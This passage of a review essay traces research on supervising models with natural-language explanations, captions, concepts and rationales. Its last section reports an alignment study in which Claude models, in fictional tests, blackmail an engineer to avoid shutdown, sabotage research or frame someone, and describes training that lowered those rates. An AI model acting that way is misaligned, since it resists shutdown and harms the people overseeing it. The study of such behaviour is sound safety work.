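The margins of error are about one point, so L3 and language-shaped learning are tied on ShapeWorld. On Birds, L3 does worse than using no language. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to write descriptions from so few captions, and some of the descriptions they sampled from L3's decoder give the wrong color for the bird. They conclude that L3's benefit probably comes from how language affects its image network during training. Dropping the text at test time also makes classification up to 50 times faster.

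Andreas and colleagues had already tried an auxiliary language loss and reached the opposite conclusion. In their ShapeWorld test, the auxiliary loss scored 64%, no better than the baseline, while L3 scored 70%. Mu and colleagues think the loss didn't help because the earlier version used separate networks for the example pictures and the new ones, and trained only the first to predict language. That explanation is plausible for images, but L3 also did better on a text-editing task, scoring 76% against 62% for the baseline and 59% for the auxiliary loss. Mu and colleagues limit their own claim to visual tasks of the kind they tested. Poor descriptions clearly limit L3's accuracy, since its ShapeWorld score rose to 78% when Andreas and colleagues supplied the true description.

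Language-shaped learning needs few captions. The Birds result uses 20 captions per species, or 2,000 for the 100 training species, and adding more brought little further gain. Mu and colleagues call the method "more data efficient", but they varied the number of captions, not the number of labeled photographs, so their results don't measure how many photographs a caption replaces.

The gain on Birds may also depend on a weak starting point. Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka (2022), in *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions*, first trained their image network to classify the training species in the ordinary way. Without text, the network then scored 62.2%, and adding a decoder as an auxiliary loss raised this to only 63.1%, within the margin of error.

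### Would a list of attributes do as well?

Mu and colleagues tried four altered versions of the captions. Captions with only the color words, or with only those words removed, helped less than the full captions on both tasks. Scrambling the word order hurt performance on Birds but made little difference on ShapeWorld. Giving each class another class's captions hurt performance on ShapeWorld, while on Birds the model did no worse than the baseline without language.

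One objection to the ShapeWorld result is that if word order hardly matters, a caption works much like a list of attributes, and a list might be enough. Tokmakov, Wang and Hebert (2018) had used such lists in *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition*. Their training pulls an image's representation toward the attributes of its class, such as a curved beak, and pushes it away from other attributes. It needs no attributes for new classes. They labeled 159 attributes for a subset of the ImageNet photo collection in only three days by describing each category once instead of every image.

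Mu and colleagues accept that attributes would probably bring similar gains, but argue that language is more natural for annotators, doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which features matter, and already exists in large quantities. These arguments are about convenience, and they are good ones for a new domain where nobody has drawn up a list of attributes. But Mu and colleagues did not test captions against attributes directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Attributes for Few-Shot Recognition*, later used attributes to raise a prototype network's accuracy on birds from 51.3% to 74.8%. Their example pictures come with attributes at test time too, so the result doesn't settle how captions compare with attributes.

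### Readable or accurate

Both 2020 systems gain accuracy by giving up something that a person could read. If ExpBERT uses one probability per explanation, a developer can see that the model gave "Tom Brady's wife is Gisele Bündchen" a probability of, say, 0.97. That version scored 5.1 points lower than the version with full vectors on Spouse, 2.7 lower on Disease and 2.6 lower on TACRED. On Disease, it did no better than using no explanations. Even this version isn't fully readable, because the classifier still receives opaque vectors for the relation descriptions. Murty and colleagues present explanations as a way to regain control over a model's inductive biases, but they measured only F1 and didn't test whether changing an explanation changes the model's behavior as its writer intended.

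Language-shaped learning produces no text at test time. Afham, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Rich Semantics Improve Few-Shot Learning*, replaced its decoder with a stronger one and suggested keeping the new decoder as a debugging tool, to show which attributes the model had mistaken. Nishida and colleagues tested a similar idea by checking whether the model classified images correctly more often when their generated captions were better. For a decoder used only in training, the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.22, and none was statistically significant. A fluent caption from such a decoder is therefore weak evidence about why the classifier made a mistake.

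Nishida and colleagues' own model bases its decision on both the image and the caption it generates. It scored 67.5% with its own captions, 73.1% with human ones and 58.9% with random ones, so a user can change the answer by editing the caption. But the image also influences the decision directly, and a reader can't see that influence in the caption.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which Liang co-wrote, removed that second route. Its model first predicts named concepts, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray, and then bases its answer only on those predictions, so correcting a concept changes the answer in a traceable way. Correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error in grading arthritis from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset's annotations, not from people using the system. Before any corrections,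 the bottleneck did not increase the error on x-rays, but on birds it raised the error rate from 17.5% to between 19.9% and 24.3%. Using the same bird attributes as an auxiliary loss, much as language-shaped learning uses captions, gave the lowest error, 16.2%, but did not allow such corrections. Koh and colleagues note that models like ExpBERT don't allow them either.

The conflict persists in newer concept models. Concept scores between 0 and 1 can carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts' names suggest, which researchers call leakage. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), strict yes/no concepts leak little and reach high accuracy after many corrections, but they start with much lower accuracy than softer scores and improve slowly at first. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that corrections, again taken from dataset labels, raise accuracy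 on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) comes closest to L3 because its classifier decides from a caption alone. Adding one typical concept of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the hardest classes, but choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class.

People's corrections to a model's concepts are less reliable than corrections taken from a dataset's labels. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 12 people with dermatology expertise and 104 mostly non-expert blackjack players, and found that corrections did not significantly improve accuracy. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 705 participants sort either sparrows or emails with a model's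 help. About a third of those who could correct concepts never did, and in the sparrow study participants changed only 33% of the wrong ones. Those who made corrections identified 86% of the sparrows, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, although they may have been more motivated to begin with. Corrections brought no significant gain with the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of judgment.

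## 2021 to 2026: language models read the explanations

Liang's interests shifted soon after the 2020 papers because of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. In a 2022 interview with his Stanford colleague Chris Potts on the CS224U Podcast, Liang singled out its in-context learning, the ability to take on a new task from instructions or a few examples in its input, with no further training. He had been a skeptic who came from semantic parsing, where systems are more formal, and from adversarial tests that showed how easily models break. He said he had joined the new field "with reluctance", but in 2021 he started a Stanford center to study foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. "I would not have started a center based on BERT," he told Potts, referring to the model inside ExpBERT.

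He also regretted that current models, in his view, can't be "correct by construction", because nobody designs their abilities, which emerge from training data. Developers correct them afterwards, for example by training them on people's preferences between answers. Liang found this reactive, because the model does something bad, someone tells it not to, and then it does something else bad. "What's the sample complexity of taming this model?" he asked, meaning how many examples it would take.

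The bandwidth argument applies to that question too, since "Don't do that" carries little more information than a yes/no label, while a reason might also cover cases that nobody has corrected yet. Liang didn't propose explanations as the answer, though. In Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024), he said GPT-3 was why he turned from finding new ways to break models to understanding them, applying them and studying their social effects.

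### When captions help an image model

In 2022 Liang also co-wrote a study of language supervision at a much larger scale than the bird captions. OpenAI's CLIP had learned image representations from captioned pictures, and researchers disagreed about whether the captions explained its strong performance. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, a similar method that uses no text.

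SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture, by cropping or blurring it for instance, and trains a network to give both copies similar representations. CLIP pairs one altered copy with the picture's caption instead. Both methods minimize

loss = −log [ exp( s(z, z₊) / τ ) / Σ exp( s(z, zₙ) / τ ) ]

Here z is the representation of a picture, z₊ is that of its partner, s measures their similarity and τ is a constant. The sum runs over the partner and the unrelated items in the same batch. The loss is small when a picture is closer to its partner than to the unrelated items, so the choice of partner determines what the representation has to preserve. The network learns to ignore blur if the partner is a blurred copy, but if the partner is a caption about a man riding a wave on a surfboard, it learns to encode the man, the wave and the surfboard.

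Santurkar and colleagues used the same image network, pictures and alterations for both methods. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its representations for each of 12 other datasets, with subjects such as cars and flowers. The table shows average accuracy after training on COCO, a collection of about 120,000 photographs, each with five captions written by paid workers.

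| Supervision during training on COCO | Average accuracy on other datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Object labels | 47.2 |
| Images only (SimCLR) | 56.0 |
| One human caption per image (CLIP) | 57.5 |
| One artificial caption listing every labeled object | 59.2 |
| Human captions, sampled from five per image | 61.3 |

One caption per image adds only 1.5 points, and sampling a different caption each time adds another 3.8. The artificial captions offer evidence on whether a list of attributes would work as well as language, a question Mu and colleagues left open. A complete list of objects in consistent wording beat a single human caption, but with five captions per image, human captions beat artificial ones by at least two points. Human captions therefore contain useful information beyond the names of objects, but the model needs several per image to benefit from it.

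CLIP, which learns from captions, did worse than SimCLR, which doesn't, when the dataset was small. This happened with fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions (filtered web captions) or 500,000 from YFCC (Flickr photographs with their owners' titles). With 100,000 YFCC photographs, CLIP scored 34.7 and SimCLR 55.5. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced the titles with machine-written descriptions of the same photographs, CLIP's score rose to 54.8, and to 58.8 with five descriptions per photograph. So the main problem was the titles, which rarely describe what is visible in the photograph. They estimated that one captioned COCO image is worth two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

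With enough data, CLIP outperformed SimCLR on all three collections, and adding images did not let SimCLR catch up. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that captions can be worth more than any number of images. Their largest training sets had two million images, so they are extrapolating from a performance curve that flattens.

The thresholds, including the one of 50,000 images, apply only when captions replace other supervision. Language-shaped learning improved bird recognition with 2,000 captions, but Mu and colleagues added those captions to class labels, so the network could still learn from the labels when the captions were wrong. In CLIP the caption replaces the second altered picture, so a network with poor captions has little else to learn from.

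### A prompt instead of a parser

Liang told Potts that foundation models could help semantic parsers improve, but for labeling functions they made the parser unnecessary. In *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), Smith, Fries and colleagues, including BabbleLabble's first author Hancock, wrote each rule as a question for a language model. One existing rule for Spouse was a Python function that looked for eight words such as "sister" and "uncle" between the two names and voted "not married" if it found one. Its replacement asks whether the two people are family members and turns a "yes" into the same vote. This covers relatives missing from the list, but it can also produce a "not married" vote for spouses, since they are family members too, so other functions sometimes have to outvote it.

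Nine coded rules produced a classifier with an F1 of 37.9 on Spouse. Asking the language model T0++ directly whether each pair was married gave 41.5, with large differences between runs. Asking it the nine separate questions gave 62.9. Part of that gain came from correcting the model's bias toward particular answers; without the correction, the score was 44.9. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 all did worse on Spouse with nine questions than with one, and splitting a judgment into reasons helped only when the model could answer the separate questions well.

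Newer systems have a language model write the rules as well. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXPONA, in which GPT-4.1 receives a short task description, such as "Classify movie sentiments from reviews", and the names of the labels, then writes keyword rules as small programs. These rules are one of three kinds of labeling function in EXPONA. The other two are classifiers trained on a labeled sample of about 1.5% of the data. EXPONA also uses that sample to discard weak functions.

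The labeled sample works well by itself, which leaves less room for explanations to improve the results. On a news dataset, a small network trained on only 1,800 labels scored 80.8 for the quality of the labels it assigned. EXPONA scored 87.1, and ALCHEMIST, an earlier system that relies on programs written by a language model, scored 57.5. On text messages, training on 77 labels gave a score of 95.0, compared with 96.2 for EXPONA.

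### Do explanations still beat labels?

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, gave an early account of when explanations should help models learn. In their account, an explanation can be a target that the model learns to produce, an input that it receives with the example, or a prior that favors some models over others before training. They count ExpBERT's sentences as inputs and BabbleLabble's as priors. None of the studies they reviewed that trained language models to produce written explanations had found a gain in accuracy.

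To test explanations as inputs, they built an artificial task. Each example is a row of 20 numbers, and the first two form a code for what to count. A row that begins 962, 1 gets the label 1 if it contains more 80s than 40s, and its explanation lists the numbers that belong to code 962. For each new row, their model retrieved explanations of earlier rows and read them together with the new row. With 5,000 training rows, accuracy was above 98% with explanations and less than 65% without them. Training on 50,000 rows without explanations gave only 87%.

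On real data, however, Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from retrieving explanations on a textual entailment dataset or two relation extraction datasets, at any training set size. On TACRED, doubling the labeled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the baseline's accuracy by 1.3 points, about twice the largest gain from retrieving explanations. ExpBERT showed a larger gain on the same dataset, probably in part because its baseline was a fixed network, while Hase and Bansal fine-tuned theirs.

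Hase and Bansal also ran a test relevant to Liang's hope that explanations would steer a model toward the right rule. They arranged the training rows so that a misleading pair of numbers always agreed with the correct pair, just as "Monday" might happen to appear in every sentence about a marriage. The explanations did not make the model favor the correct pair. Hase and Bansal concluded that explanations can resolve this ambiguity only if the model can already interpret them, and they expected larger language models to learn to do so from ordinary text. They also saw an opposing trend, in which explanations add less new information when a model has already learned more.

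In later work, results depend heavily on where the explanation is placed. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to predict from a person's health history whether a dementia diagnosis would follow within five years. One version output only the label, and two others first wrote a rationale, either freely or in steps. A language model that had seen the correct labels wrote the training rationales. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random future patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 504 combinations of settings, training on labels alone averaged 0.734, compared with 0.604 for free rationales and 0.592 for stepwise ones.

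More data did not close the gap. The quality of the rationales doesn't seem to be the cause, because a clinical expert rated a sample highly for medical accuracy and for keeping to the patient's record. Su and colleagues then moved the free rationales to after the label.

| ROC-AUC | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

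This is probably because the model learns to rely on rationales written by people who know the answer, but in use it has to write its own without knowing the answer. A plausible rationale about smoking and high blood pressure fits many people who never develop dementia. If the model predicts the label first, a misleading rationale can't affect the prediction. L3 and the auxiliary language loss differed in much the same way on Birds, where generated text hurt accuracy when the model used it to reach an answer, as in L3, but helped when it was only an extra training target.

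Su and colleagues describe the third version as matching rather than beating label-only training. That is fair, since the gains are small and a second measure, which gives more weight to the rare positive cases, fell slightly for Qwen3-8B. The better order also makes the rationale less useful to a doctor trying to interpret the prediction, because the model writes it after predicting.

Rationales look more useful in misinformation detection. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had large language models check 316,000 claims step by step, then trained much smaller models on the best 200,000 of the resulting rationales. This improved accuracy by about 23% over the baseline models. Training on the verdict labels alone might also have produced a large gain, so the result doesn't show that rationales are better than labels, and it doesn't contradict the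 dementia study, which did compare the two.

Their analysis of the rationales is more informative. They scored each step by how much it supports the verdict:

Δ = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all steps but this one)

If removing a step lowers a model's confidence in the verdict from 0.9 to 0.6, the step scores 0.41. A negative score means that removing the step raises the model's confidence. Even in rationales that reached the correct verdict, about 43% of the steps had negative scores. BabbleLabble's semantic filter kept a rule if it labeled its own example correctly, which is a strong test for a rule with a single condition. But a rationale with more than ten steps can pass the same test even if much of it is irrelevant.

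### Training a language model on reasons

Liang's question about taming a model concerns how the model behaves, whereas in disease prediction the right answer is a label. Behavior is also closer to his 2017 aim of specifying goals in language. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tested whether reasons help improve a model's behavior. Liang was not involved in this work.

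*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used tests that put a model in a fictional situation where it can advance its assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers first had Claude respond to many similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

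They then generated new responses with added instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective instructions told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Again they kept only transcripts with good behavior, but these responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

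Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that reasons matter more than actions. The experiment only partly supports that, because the instructions called for honesty and deference to humans as well as reflection, which changed the responses in other ways. The earlier responses also contained some reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the new responses and delete only the passages that justify the choice. Claude, not a person, provided the reasons, so the experiment doesn't measure how much human explanation can achieve.

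A second dataset gives stronger evidence that what the model learns carries over to new situations. Its examples show a *user* facing an ethical dilemma and Claude giving advice, so they never show the model itself being tempted. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data brought the rate down to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of situations that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. This comparison is the most relevant to Liang's question because it concerns behavior that the training examples did not directly correct.

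The rate depended heavily on how the advice was written. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%, even though the answers still gave advice about the same kinds of dilemma.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target the test situations. Like ExpBERT, this method supervises a model with general statements, but it uses millions of words instead of a few dozen sentences. People can read and debate the constitution more easily than a large set of preference labels, but reading it does not show them what the model has learned.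 After this training, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.
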